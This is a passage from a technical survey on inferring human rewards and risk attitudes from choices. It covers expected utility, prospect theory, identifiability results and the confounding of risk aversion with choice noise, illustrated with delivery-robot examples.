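Many economists would refuse to choose between readings A and B. They see utility as a device for describing choices between lotteries, with no established meaning outside them. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, describes this as the dominant position since the 1950s. He quotes Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that utilities inferred from risky choices should not be interpreted as "some intrinsic amount of good in the outcome", and who called cardinal utility without risk "a meaningless concept anyway". R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook on game theory, listed as a fallacy the belief that such utilities represent strength of preference. On this view, A and B describe the same preferences, and nothing in the person's choices distinguishes them.

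Baccelli and Mongin give a technical reason for caution about the curve itself. The theorem makes u unique only if we have already decided to represent preferences by an expected value. They call such a function relatively cardinal, as opposed to absolutely cardinal. Any increasing transformation of the expected utilities represents the ranking of lotteries equally well. Suppose we score each of the user's lotteries by the square of its expected utility. The gamble between 0 and 16 minutes scores 2² = 4, and a sure saving of x minutes scores (√x)² = x. The new scores rank all lotteries exactly as before, but they rise in a straight line with sure minutes. The square root appears only if we require the score to be an average over outcomes.

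Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own view is unclear. In several passages they wrote that their utility makes it possible to order differences, so Maurice Allais and many others assumed that they were measuring riskless value. But in a footnote they described their talk of utility differences as "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion", outside the formal system. Fishburn (1989) reexamined these passages in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, partly because misleading statements about the theory kept appearing. Wakker draws on that study and thinks the truth may lie between the two readings. He reads von Neumann and Morgenstern as saying that nobody had yet given their utility a meaning apart from risk, which leaves open the possibility that somebody might. He adds that they wanted a cardinal utility for game theory, where it also served as the unit of exchange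 between players.

Economists who accept riskless value disagree about how it relates to u. According to Dyer and Sarin, John Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes, with no extra attitude to risk. That would make g a straight line and reading A the only acceptable one. Daniel Ellsberg, Peter Fishburn and others rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk, so a scale built from them need not determine choices between lotteries.

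*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which utility from risky choices also measures strength of preference, as Harsanyi's position requires. The key condition is that a person's ranking of differences in one state of the world must not depend on what they would get in the others. Suppose a shortcut may be open or blocked, and a user compares two improvements to the outcome if it is open, one from 0 to 4 minutes saved and the other from 4 to 16. The comparison must come out the same whether a blocked shortcut would delay the user by half an hour or not at all. Someone who particularly wants to avoid a wide gap between good luck and bad could reasonably reject this condition. Dyer and Sarin point out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not imply it, so a person can satisfy all four axioms and still have a curved g.

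David Bell and Raiffa accepted that g may be curved, but argued that a rational person's caution, measured by r_g, should be the same at every level of value. Then g must be −e^(−kv) for a cautious person, v for someone neutral to risk, or e^(kv) for someone who likes risk, where k is positive. Reading A meets this condition, but Reading B doesn't, because the user's r_g is 1/(2v), which falls as value rises.

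Even so, choices between lotteries cannot determine k. Let v run from 0 for no saving to 1 for a saving of 16 minutes. If k is 0, a saving of 4 minutes has a riskless value of 0.5. If the user is cautious, with k = 2, the same lottery choices imply a value of 0.28. Bell and Raiffa's restriction would still help a learner a great deal, because one reliable judgement about the sizes of two riskless steps would determine k and therefore all of v. Dyer and Sarin were not convinced that the restriction is reasonable. They note that it excludes people for whom r and m are both constant but different, unless m is zero.

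The sceptics' best argument is that v is hard to measure. Dyer and Sarin review three methods and see problems with each. One can infer v from lotteries, but only by assuming that g is a straight line. One can ask how much a person would pay to move from one outcome to another, but this works only if the value of money and the value of the outcome add together. Or one can ask people directly to compare differences, but no choice they make can confirm their answers.

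Wakker reports that separating v from u had lost popularity by the 1990s. He thinks the most fundamental reason was doubt about whether anyone can observe v. He also mentions evidence that unstable preferences, different ways of asking and measurement errors may explain differences that researchers had attributed to a gap between riskless and risky utility. The approach also relies on expected utility theory, which people violate in well-known experiments.

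Wakker keeps the idea of riskless value. He wants a single utility that exists before risk and applies to welfare, taxation and gambling alike. He compares it to mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it turned out to agree. He attributes caution that diminishing value cannot explain to the way people weigh probabilities, without changing the utility scale for outcomes.

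Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend another solution. They break the orthodox view into three claims: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal that ranking. One can accept the first claim and reject the other two, a position they find in the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Utility would then represent differences in preference as well as their order, while still being based on what people choose. They also find valuable advances in Suppes's work on choices without risk. This position would give a learner a reason to look for choices between sure outcomes that carry information about v, instead of relying on introspection.

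Whichever view is right, a robot's designer can safely average a reward learned from sure clips only if people's mistakes follow the same scale as their choices between lotteries. If utility has no meaning outside lotteries, nothing guarantees that such a reward is the right thing to average. If riskless value exists and g may be curved, the average can be wrong, as it was for the user who wanted 5 sure minutes. The scales match if mistakes follow u, or if they follow v and g is a straight line, as Harsanyi thought it should be.

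### A reward and a separate utility in sequential tasks

In a sequential task, the outcome that matters to a person is often a total that builds up over many steps. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a model with two parts for this case. A reward r describes the task, and a utility function U describes the person's attitude to risk. They assume that the person acts so as to maximise

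E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

the expected utility of the return over H steps. U is continuous and strictly increasing. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and Lazzati and Metelli set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, which fixes the shift and scale. If U bends downwards, the person avoids risk, and if it bends upwards they seek it. A straight line brings back the usual assumption that people maximise expected return.

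Lazzati and Metelli work with demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still applies because each policy is a lottery that yields various returns with various probabilities, and a person who demonstrates one policy has chosen it over all the others.

They prove that U has no effect when the environment contains no chance events, because the policy with the highest return is then best under any increasing U. Demonstrations in a deterministic simulator therefore reveal nothing about a person's attitude to risk, however many the person gives.

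When chance does play a part, the best action can depend on how much reward the person has already collected. Suppose U is the square root, and the robot must again choose between 5 sure minutes and an even chance of 0 or 16. If it has saved nothing so far, the sure option is better, at 2.24 against 2. If it has already saved 9 minutes, the sure option gives √14, or 3.74, and the gamble gives ½ × √9 + ½ × √25 = 4, so the robot should gamble. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state, so it would choose the same option both times. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task, with utilities between 0 and 4, in which the best policy of that kind falls 0.5 short of the optimum.

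To see whether people behave like this, the researchers asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step task with money rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected. This is evidence against a model in which people simply maximise expected money, though it comes from a small group of colleagues describing hypothetical choices. It does not show that the 10 were cautious about risk in the sense of a curved g, because people for whom extra money has diminishing value would also change their choices as their winnings grew.

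Lazzati and Metelli then ask what a learner can find out about U when it already knows the reward, the environment and the person's exact policy. In general, many utility functions fit. One of their examples has two actions. The first leads to a return of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, each with probability ¼. The second leads to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. A person who takes the first action could have either of these utility functions, among others:

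| Return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible U | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Second possible U | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The first action has an expected utility of 0.505 under the first function and about 0.75 under the second. The second action has an expected utility of 0.015 under the first function and 0.5 under the second, so a person with either function would choose the first action. If the environment changes so that the second action leads to a return of 1 with probability 30% and otherwise 0, its expected utility becomes 0.597 under both functions. A person with the first function would then switch to the second action, while a person with the second function would not. Even unlimited demonstrations in the original environment could not have shown the robot which function the person had.

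They prove similar results for a change in the reward and for two other uses of the learned utility. A policy that is almost optimal under one of the functions that fit can be far from optimal under another. Two functions that fit can also assign substantially different values to the same policy.

Demonstrations in several environments narrow down the possible utilities, because U has to fit all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in tasks with at least three states, two actions and two steps, the learner can identify U uniquely if it knows the optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and every possible reward. Varying the environment works like varying p in the minutes example, which revealed the utility of an intermediate outcome. No experiment could cover every environment, and Lazzati and Metelli present the theorem as evidence that varied environments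 can help rather than as a practical procedure.

All these results take the reward as given. A robot would usually have to learn r and U together, which Lazzati and Metelli leave to future work. Sequential tasks help because their rewards add up. If a user doesn't care whether a route saves 8 minutes on each of two legs or 16 minutes on one and none on the other, the reward for saving 16 minutes must be twice the reward for saving 8.

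But this would not distinguish between readings A and B. Under both readings, only the total matters to the user, so the model would give both the same reward, proportional to minutes, and the same square-root U. Lazzati and Metelli call U the person's risk attitude, but U could equally describe how each extra minute adds less value as the total grows.

Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) make a different division in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. In their model, each state has a cost, and a cautious person gives extra weight to the worst part of the distribution of costs. The learner designs a series of environments and watches what the person does in each. Cheng and colleagues prove that randomly designed environments eventually reveal both the costs and the weighting, provided the learner starts with a finite list of candidates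 that includes the true combination.

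## What does an expected-utility learner infer when people do not weigh outcomes by their probabilities?

Readings A, B and C differ on what the delivery robot's user values, but under all three the user weighs each outcome by its probability, which real people often don't do. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) describes someone who prefers $100,000 for certain to a coin toss for $300,000, but prefers a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. Both choices seem natural, yet expected utility rules out the combination, because the second pair is the first with every probability of winning divided by 500,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $100,000 has more than half the utility of $300,000, and the second implies that $100,000 has less than half.

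Professionals also choose in ways that expected utility rules out. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two related choices between bets on the Dow Jones index, and 53% chose a combination that violates the independence axiom.

A learner that assumes expected utility cannot represent distorted probabilities, so it can fit answers that depend on them only by changing the values it assigns to the outcomes.

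### Cumulative prospect theory

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed cumulative prospect theory to describe how people choose, not how they ought to. It modifies expected utility in several ways.

People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, which is whatever they treat as neutral. Someone who expects the robot at noon sees an arrival at 12:05 as a loss, but would see it as a gain if they expected the robot at 12:10.

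A value function v then gives each gain or loss a number. Tversky and Kahneman used

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent makes each additional unit count for a little less. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. Under this function, a gain of 10 is worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1. The exponent and the factor are medians from 25 graduate students, who typically accepted a chance of losing $50 only if they had an equal chance of winning about $101.

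A weighting function w turns probabilities into weights. It leaves 0 and 1 alone, raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Prelec derived a convenient form from axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a).

If a is 1, the weight equals the probability. If a is between 0 and 1, Prelec's curve overweights probabilities below 1/e, about 37%, and underweights those above it. With a = 0.61, a 2% chance gets a weight of 0.10 and a 20% chance gets 0.26.

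Finally, the theory is cumulative because it applies w to running totals of probability, not to each outcome's probability separately. Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of bumping a pedestrian and an 18% chance of making them flinch. We start with the worst loss, so the bump's decision weight is w(0.02) = 0.10. The flinch's decision weight is the increase in w when we add its probability to the total, w(0.20) − w(0.02) = 0.16. Gains work the same way, starting from the best. The value of an option is the sum of each outcome's v times its decision weight.

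If people weighted each outcome separately, describing a risk differently could change its total weight. Splitting the 2% chance of a bump into two 1% chances of bumps with almost equal force would raise the combined weight from 0.10 to 0.16.

### How a rare bump comes to look expensive

We can isolate the weighting function's effect on a learner by leaving out the value function. Suppose that in the corridor a clean pass has a reward of 0, a bump has a reward of −10 and each second of waiting has a reward of −0.1. The learner knows the reward for waiting and has to estimate the reward for a bump. It offers the person a choice between waiting and going ahead with a given chance of a bump, and adjusts the length of the wait until the person is indifferent.

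At a 2% chance, the person gives the bump a weight of 0.10, so going ahead feels as bad as a sure cost of 1 and they will accept a wait of ten seconds. A learner that assumes expected utility reasons that 0.02 times the cost must equal 1, and concludes that a bump costs 50. Other probabilities give other answers:

| Chance of a bump | Weight the person gives it | Longest wait they accept | Cost the learner infers |
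|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 10 seconds | 50 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 14 seconds | 28 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 26 seconds | 13 |
| 37% | 0.37 | 37 seconds | 10 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 51 seconds | 8.6 |

The error has no effect while the robot stays where the chance of a bump is 2%. It multiplies its learned penalty of 50 by 0.02 to get 1, and waits exactly as long as the person would. In a busy corridor with a 20% chance of a bump, it will wait up to 100 seconds, while the person would wait no more than 26. A robot that learned a penalty of 13 in the busy corridor makes the opposite error in the quiet one, where it waits less than three seconds and the person wants ten.

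More answers about the 2% risk would not help, since a bump penalty of 50 weighted at 0.02 and a penalty of 10 weighted at 0.10 predict the same choices. Asking about a 20% risk as well does expose the problem, because under expected utility ten times the risk should justify ten times the wait, whatever the penalty. The person's limit rises only from 10 seconds to 26, so an expected-utility learner cannot fit both answers with any single penalty.

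A learner that assumes Prelec's function can even recover the true cost from comparisons at two probabilities. The ratio of 2.6 fits only a = 0.61, and the cost must then be 10. Without that assumption, a cost of 20 with weights of 0.05 and 0.13 fits just as well. Asking about a bump that is certain to happen would settle the cost, because w(1) is 1 in every version of the theory. Some other kinds of question avoid the weights altogether.

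Tversky and Kahneman's participants show the same pattern with money. At the median, they found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 50% chance as bad as a sure loss of $42. A learner that assumed expected utility and a constant value per dollar would infer from the 5% answer that losing $100 is as bad as losing $160, and from the 50% answer that it is only as bad as losing $84. The participants overweight rare losses and underweight likely ones, so the same people can look cautious in one query and reckless in the next. Their choices were risk-averse 80% of the time when the chance of a loss was 10% or less, and risk-seeking 87% of the time when it was 50% or more.

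### Where the 0.61 comes from

The exponent of 0.61 belongs to a different function. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it for

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and only for gains. Their estimate for losses was 0.69. Tung and colleagues put both numbers into Prelec's function, which changes the size of the error for rare events:

| Weighting function | Inferred cost at 2% | Inferred cost at 20% |
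|---|---|---|
| Prelec, 0.61 | 50 | 13 |
| Prelec, 0.69 | 39 | 12 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 0.61 | 41 | 13 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 0.69 | 31 | 13 |

A bump is a loss, so the last row is the one that follows from the original estimates. The true penalty is 10 in every row. The choice of function hardly matters at 20%, but at 2% the learner might overstate the penalty threefold or fivefold, depending on the function. Even the threefold figure is uncertain, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

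Prelec's function is a reasonable choice. Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of the theory to experimental data, and the best version combined Prelec's function with a power value function and logistic choice, as Tung and colleagues do. A typical exponent is harder to establish. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers that used several weighting functions. The average sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 means no distortion, but results varied widely between studies and were influenced by the method of questioning. Estimates of the theory's parameters also tend to be correlated.

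All of these studies told people the probabilities. Imai and colleagues note that many studies find the opposite distortion when people have to learn the probabilities by sampling, as someone who watches clips of a robot does. If a rater's weights followed Prelec's function with an exponent of 1.2, a 2% chance would get a weight of about 0.006. The learner would then infer a penalty of 3 for a bump whose true penalty is 10, and the robot would take too many risks.

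### Robots that learn from simulated people

Tung and colleagues tested how wrongly assuming that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities affects a robot moving among pedestrians. Their two-dimensional simulator covered corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces, with scenes such as a head-on encounter or a group blocking the way. The robot had seven actions: go forward, slow down, stop, turn left, turn right, and go forward to the left or right. They simulated each action in each scene 50 times and recorded the five features of their reward function, including clearance and collisions. They treated the 50 runs as the action's lottery, with each run an equally likely outcome, so a collision in one run counted as a 2% risk.

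Simulated teachers compared pairs of actions using the reward weights given earlier. One followed expected utility, another used Tversky and Kahneman's prospect-theory parameters, and a third, called "Strong", exaggerated those parameters, with a loss aversion of 3 and weighting exponents of 0.50. Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the teachers' answers. One assumed expected utility and fitted only the five reward weights. The other assumed prospect theory and fitted its parameters jointly with the weights.

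Tung and colleagues scored each learner by its regret on new scenes, defined as the value of the action the true user model would choose minus the value of the action the learned model chose. They averaged the results over five random seeds. When the teacher followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner had lower regret. They attribute this to the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters, which were unnecessary in this case and took more data to fit. When the teacher followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better. Its regret kept falling as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

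More data would not correct the expected-utility learner, because its reward is a weighted sum of features, so the value of an action depends only on the average of each feature over the 50 runs. Suppose one action always leaves half a metre of clearance, and another leaves a metre in half the runs and none in the rest. If they are otherwise alike, the learner must rate them equally whatever feature weights it chooses. A teacher with a curved value function and distorted probability weights usually won't rate them equally.

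The experiment does not isolate probability weighting, because the prospect-theory learner also had a curved value function and loss aversion, and either could account for part of its advantage. An expected-utility learner with a curved utility function would have been a fairer comparison.

Tung and colleagues conclude that their prospect-theory learner "can separate reward weights from risk sensitivity". Their evidence is indirect, because they report regret and do not compare the learned weights with the true ones. A learner could choose good actions even if its collision weight were too large and its loss-aversion parameter too small. They also don't specify whether the "value" in their measure of regret is an expected reward or a prospect-theory value. The two call for different behaviour, since a robot does well on the second by sharing the user's distortions. No people took part, and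 the prospect-theory teachers followed the same family of formulas that the matching learner assumed. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with people to future work.

### Experiments with people

Kwon and colleagues had already tested prospect theory on people working with or around robots, though for a different purpose. Their robot was given the rewards and probabilities and had to predict what a person would do. They compared prospect theory with the noisily rational model, in which utility equals the stated reward.

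Kwon and colleagues asked 30 participants in an online survey to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a late fee for the car. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5%, which made accelerating the better choice on average, or 95%, which made stopping better. The survey also varied whether participants had a time limit of eight seconds and how much they knew about the probability. Most participants chose to stop in every condition. Prospect theory and the noisily rational model predicted this equally well at 95%, but only prospect theory predicted it well at 5%. The logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices averaged −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for the noisily rational model over all conditions. Lower values mean better predictions.

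The second task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. A large majority of 50 online participants preferred the stable tower, and the two models scored −8.7 and −1.3. Ten people then built towers with a real robot, and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used prospect theory to predict which cup its partner would take, it got in the way less often, so the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

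These studies show that it helps a robot to expect caution, but they are weaker evidence that people distort probabilities. The noisily rational model can never predict that most people will choose the option with the lower average reward, so its closest prediction for the towers was an even split. An expected-utility model with a curved utility can predict the observed choice. If utility is the square root of points, the stable tower is worth 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0. Overweighting small probabilities makes the choice harder to explain, because it makes a 20% chance of 105 points more attractive. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, prospect theory values the unstable tower at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0, so it predicts the wrong choice. It fitted the data because Kwon and colleagues estimated its parameters anew, and they acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead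 to overfitting.

A smaller study in their appendix comes closer to testing the weights. Seventeen people played two games in which they had a 95% chance of being in one maze and a 5% chance of being in another with different rewards. Twelve of them gave up a sure reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25. Fifteen gave up a better average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. At least ten people must have done both, as we would expect if people overweight small probabilities. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to one game and tested it on the other, and prospect theory explained the new choices better.

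### Can behaviour separate a reward from a decision rule?

People might depart from expected utility in many ways besides probability weighting, so a learner that allows for probability weighting may still have the wrong model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, however much of it a learner sees.

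Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a decision rule D, which they call a planner. D takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the person's behaviour is D(R). A learner sees the behaviour and has to infer both R and D. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because D can be a rule that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Answers to comparisons are also behaviour, so the theorem applies even to a complete record of someone's answers to every possible query.

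Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simple explanations does not remove such contrived rules. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the rule together. We could say that the person who waits ten seconds to avoid a 2% chance of a bump dislikes bumps and overweights small probabilities, or that they love bumps and consistently choose whatever serves their wishes worst. Switching from the first explanation to the second reverses the sign of both the reward and the rule, which adds almost nothing to the program's length and leaves every prediction the same.

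Other absurd accounts of a person's behaviour are probably simpler than the sensible one. The person might want nothing and act from fixed habits, or might want exactly the actions they take, each for its own sake. Either account needs little more than a list of the behaviour. A sensible account must also specify which biases the person has and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this requires information the behaviour does not contain. Observing the person in more environments helps with many other ambiguities but does not remove this one.

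In practice, we don't need to consider every possible decision rule. We can assume that a person follows cumulative prospect theory. Prelec states that preferences satisfying the theory's axioms determine the weighting functions uniquely and the value function up to its unit. Choices between suitable lotteries can then separate value from weighting, as the questions about a 2% chance of a bump, a 20% chance and a certain bump did in the corridor. The data can also be evidence against a restricted model. Choices at two probabilities were enough to reject expected utility, and other patterns of choice would rule out prospect theory.

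Armstrong and Mindermann would accept much of this. They hope that a few assumptions about the reward and the rule will be sufficient, given enough data, but they argue that some of these assumptions must come from outside the data. They call those assumptions normative because they include a view about what counts as a reasonable choice. One example, which few would object to, is that people don't reliably pursue what they hate.

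Whether overweighting is a mistake is more contentious. The person in the corridor may be misjudging a 2% risk, in which case a robot that has learned the true cost of 10 should wait only two seconds on their behalf. But they may dislike being exposed to the risk at all, and then they do want the ten-second wait. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a similar problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

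Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a robot that treats the distortion as a mistake. The robot observed a simulated person choosing repeatedly between two gambles, inferred the rewards from those choices using the person's known prospect-theory parameters, and then chose on the person's behalf without the distortion. When the riskier gamble was better on average, this raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. An undistorted player working alone earned 100.4. When the safer gamble was better, correcting the person's caution lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2.

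## Can random errors be mistaken for caution about risk?

Koller and colleagues gave their simulated robot its user's prospect-theory parameters. A real robot has to estimate both such parameters and β from the user's answers. When the shape of the utility function is known, the trade-off between β and the size of the reward is often harmless, because the unit of reward doesn't affect how options rank. The trade-off can do more harm when the learner also has to estimate how curved utility is, because in the usual formulas, changing the curvature also changes the unit.

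Economists often describe curvature with one number, r:

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r),

with the natural logarithm taking over at r = 1. If r is 0, utility is a straight line. The higher r is, the more the person will give up to avoid a gamble, whether from caution or because extra units matter less to them.

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two weekly plans. One saves its user 50 minutes for certain. The other is equally likely to save 100 minutes or 10. With β = 1, the logistic choice model predicts the following:

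| r | Sure saving as good as the gamble | Utility of the sure plan minus expected utility of the gamble | Chance of choosing the sure plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 minutes | −5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 43 minutes | 0.98 | 73% |
| 1 | 32 minutes | 0.46 | 61% |
| 2 | 18 minutes | 0.035 | 51% |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 0.002 | 50% |

A user with r = 2 would give up the gamble for a sure 18 minutes, so they should easily choose a sure 50. Yet the model predicts that they choose the sure plan only about half the time, while a user with r = 0.5, who is much more willing to gamble, chooses it 73% of the time.

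The formula causes this by setting the slope of u to 1 at x = 1, whatever r is. One unit of utility is therefore the value of an extra minute to someone who has saved one minute so far. At 50 minutes, an extra minute is worth 0.14 of that unit if r is 0.5 but only 0.0004 if r is 2. Every difference around 50 minutes shrinks as r rises, and with β fixed, smaller differences mean more mistakes. Expected utility also permits us to make the unit the value of an extra minute at 50 minutes. The gaps then become 6.9 for r = 0.5 and 88 for r = 2, and the more cautious user is again more likely to choose the sure plan.

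A learner that fixes β at 1 and estimates only r can mistake random clicking for extreme caution. A very high r fits random answers well because it makes the utility gaps tiny, and so predicts an even split on every query with savings above one minute. The learner can also underestimate the caution of a user who answers carefully. Suppose a user with r = 2 and β = 100 chooses the sure plan 97% of the time. With β fixed at 1, no value of r gives more than 73%, so the learner settles on r = 0.5. If the sure plan later saves only 30 minutes, the robot will choose the gamble, because it estimates that the gamble is worth 43 minutes to the user when it is actually worth 18.

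### Estimating curvature and consistency together

If β can vary, the learner can fit people who are both careful and cautious, but a single query can't show which combination of r and β is right. A user who chooses the sure plan 73% of the time could have r = 0.5 and β = 1, or r = 2 and β = 28. Comparing the gamble with a sure 30 minutes distinguishes the two, since a user with the first pair of values would take the sure saving 10% of the time and a user with the second would take it 65% of the time.

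Even with both queries, the errors in the estimates of r and β are correlated. Suppose r is 0.5, β is 1 and the user answers each query 100 times independently. A standard calculation from the logistic formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for r and 23% for β, with a correlation of 0.83 between the errors. If chance makes the user look more cautious than they are, it will usually make them look more consistent too. On its own, the query about 50 minutes provides almost no information about r, because the choice probability peaks at r = 0.5, so small changes in r barely affect it.

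Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2018), in *Psychological parameters have units*, use dimensional analysis, a method from physics, to explain why researchers find a strong correlation between estimates of risk aversion (r) and sensitivity to differences in value (β). If value is measured in minutes, utility is measured in minutes raised to the power 1 − r. β must cancel that unit, so its own unit depends on r. They conclude that comparing sensitivities between people with different levels of risk aversion is meaningless.

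Suppose Ana has r = 0.5 and β = 1, and Ben has r = 2 and β = 20, when time is measured in minutes. Ben looks twenty times as sensitive. If the researcher records the same savings in hours, the values of β that predict exactly the same answers are 7.7 for Ana and 0.33 for Ben, so Ana now looks far more sensitive even though neither person has changed.

The entanglement of r and β also weakens conclusions about either parameter alone. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that strong correlations between parameters make them harder to estimate and interpret. A robot with the wrong r and a compensating β may predict its user's choices well as long as new queries resemble the old ones, but the compensation can fail when the stakes change. For example, the predictions from the combinations (0.5, 1) and (2,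 28) agree when the sure option is 50 minutes but differ when it is 30.

### How general is the problem?

The same reversal occurs with other gambles and other error distributions. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider any two gambles where people with low r prefer one and people with high r prefer the other. In a sensible model, the chance of choosing the riskier gamble should fall steadily as r rises. They study models that add independent, identically distributed errors to the options' expected utilities and use either the formula above or the other common one, in which absolute risk aversion is constant. They prove that in all such models, the chance of choosing the riskier gamble starts to rise beyond some level of r.

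This can happen at ordinary levels of risk aversion. One example offers a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. Anyone whose coefficient of risk aversion, r, is above 0.19 prefers the $5. Under the logistic model, however, the chance of choosing the gamble begins to rise again at r = 0.75.

Larger payoffs make this problem worse because, as Apesteguia and Ballester show, they move the turning point down towards the value of r at which the two options are equally good. For the weekly plans, that value is about 0.22 and the turning point is about 0.5. Recording the savings in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every payoff by 60 and, if β stays at 1, moves the turning point to about 0.35. If a user then picked the sure plan every time, a learner that kept β at 1 would estimate r at about 0.35, however cautious the user was.

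The same fault affects estimates of patience, which corresponds to the discount factor in a robot's return. Apesteguia and Ballester compare two streams of $15,000 a year, one that pays $21,000 instead in year 10 and one that pays $20,000 instead in year 5. Someone who discounts at more than about 4% a year prefers the earlier bonus, and should choose it more reliably as the rate rises. Under the logistic model, the choice becomes less reliable above 19%, because heavy discounting shrinks the value of both bonuses towards zero. Apesteguia and Ballester consider this less of a practical concern because, at realistic rates, the reversal occurs only with very distant payoffs.

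A reanalysis of an experiment with 253 people tested whether the choice of model affects real estimates. The average r was 0.66 when errors were added to expected utilities and 0.75 when they were added to r itself. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. For the weekly plans, raising r from 0.66 to 0.75 would lower the value of the gamble from 39 sure minutes to 37, which hardly matters, while raising it from 1.46 to 1.87 would lower the value from 24 to 19. Nobody knows these participants' true r, so the comparison can't establish that the higher estimates are correct. It does agree with the theory's prediction that the usual model understates risk aversion, especially for the most cautious people. For time preferences, the two models gave almost identical results.

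### Repairs and what they assume

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop the unit from changing with r. *Stochastically More Risk Averse* (Wilcox, 2011) introduces contextual utility, which divides the gap in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the query, here 100 and 10 minutes, before applying β. Another approach keeps expected utility free of error and lets r vary from one answer to the next. A third converts each option into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is equally good, and adds the error to that.

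The table shows the chance of choosing the sure 50 minutes under each. The values of β are 10, 2 and 0.1 respectively, and were chosen only to give readable percentages. They can't be compared with each other because their units differ.

| r | Errors on expected utility | Contextual utility | Varying r | Errors on certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 36% | 39% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 67% | 64% | 66% |
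| 1 | 61% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | 51% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

All three repairs put the users in the right order in this example, but for different reasons.

Contextual utility assumes that people judge a difference relative to the range of outcomes in the query. Adding an outcome that hardly matters can therefore change how consistently the model predicts a person will choose. If both plans gain a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 minutes, the range for a user with r = 0 grows from 90 minutes to 990, and the predicted chance of choosing the better plan falls from 64% to 51%. That drop seems implausible, since most people would ignore such an unlikely outcome. In one data set, Wilcox found that contextual utility explained choices at least as well as other models of error, and its advantage was clearest in prediction. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can still give the wrong order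 when a query involves more than three possible outcomes.

They recommend letting r vary, and prove that this gives the right order for every pair in which caution favours one option. If r has a logistic distribution, the chance of choosing the sure plan is σ(β(r − 0.22)), where 0.22 is the value of r at which the plans are equally good. This assumes that a person answers each query perfectly for the r they have at that moment. Such a person would never choose a sure 50 minutes over a sure 100, since every r favours the larger saving. A single accidental choice of the 50 minutes would give the model a likelihood of zero, so a practical version also needs a small chance of a random answer.

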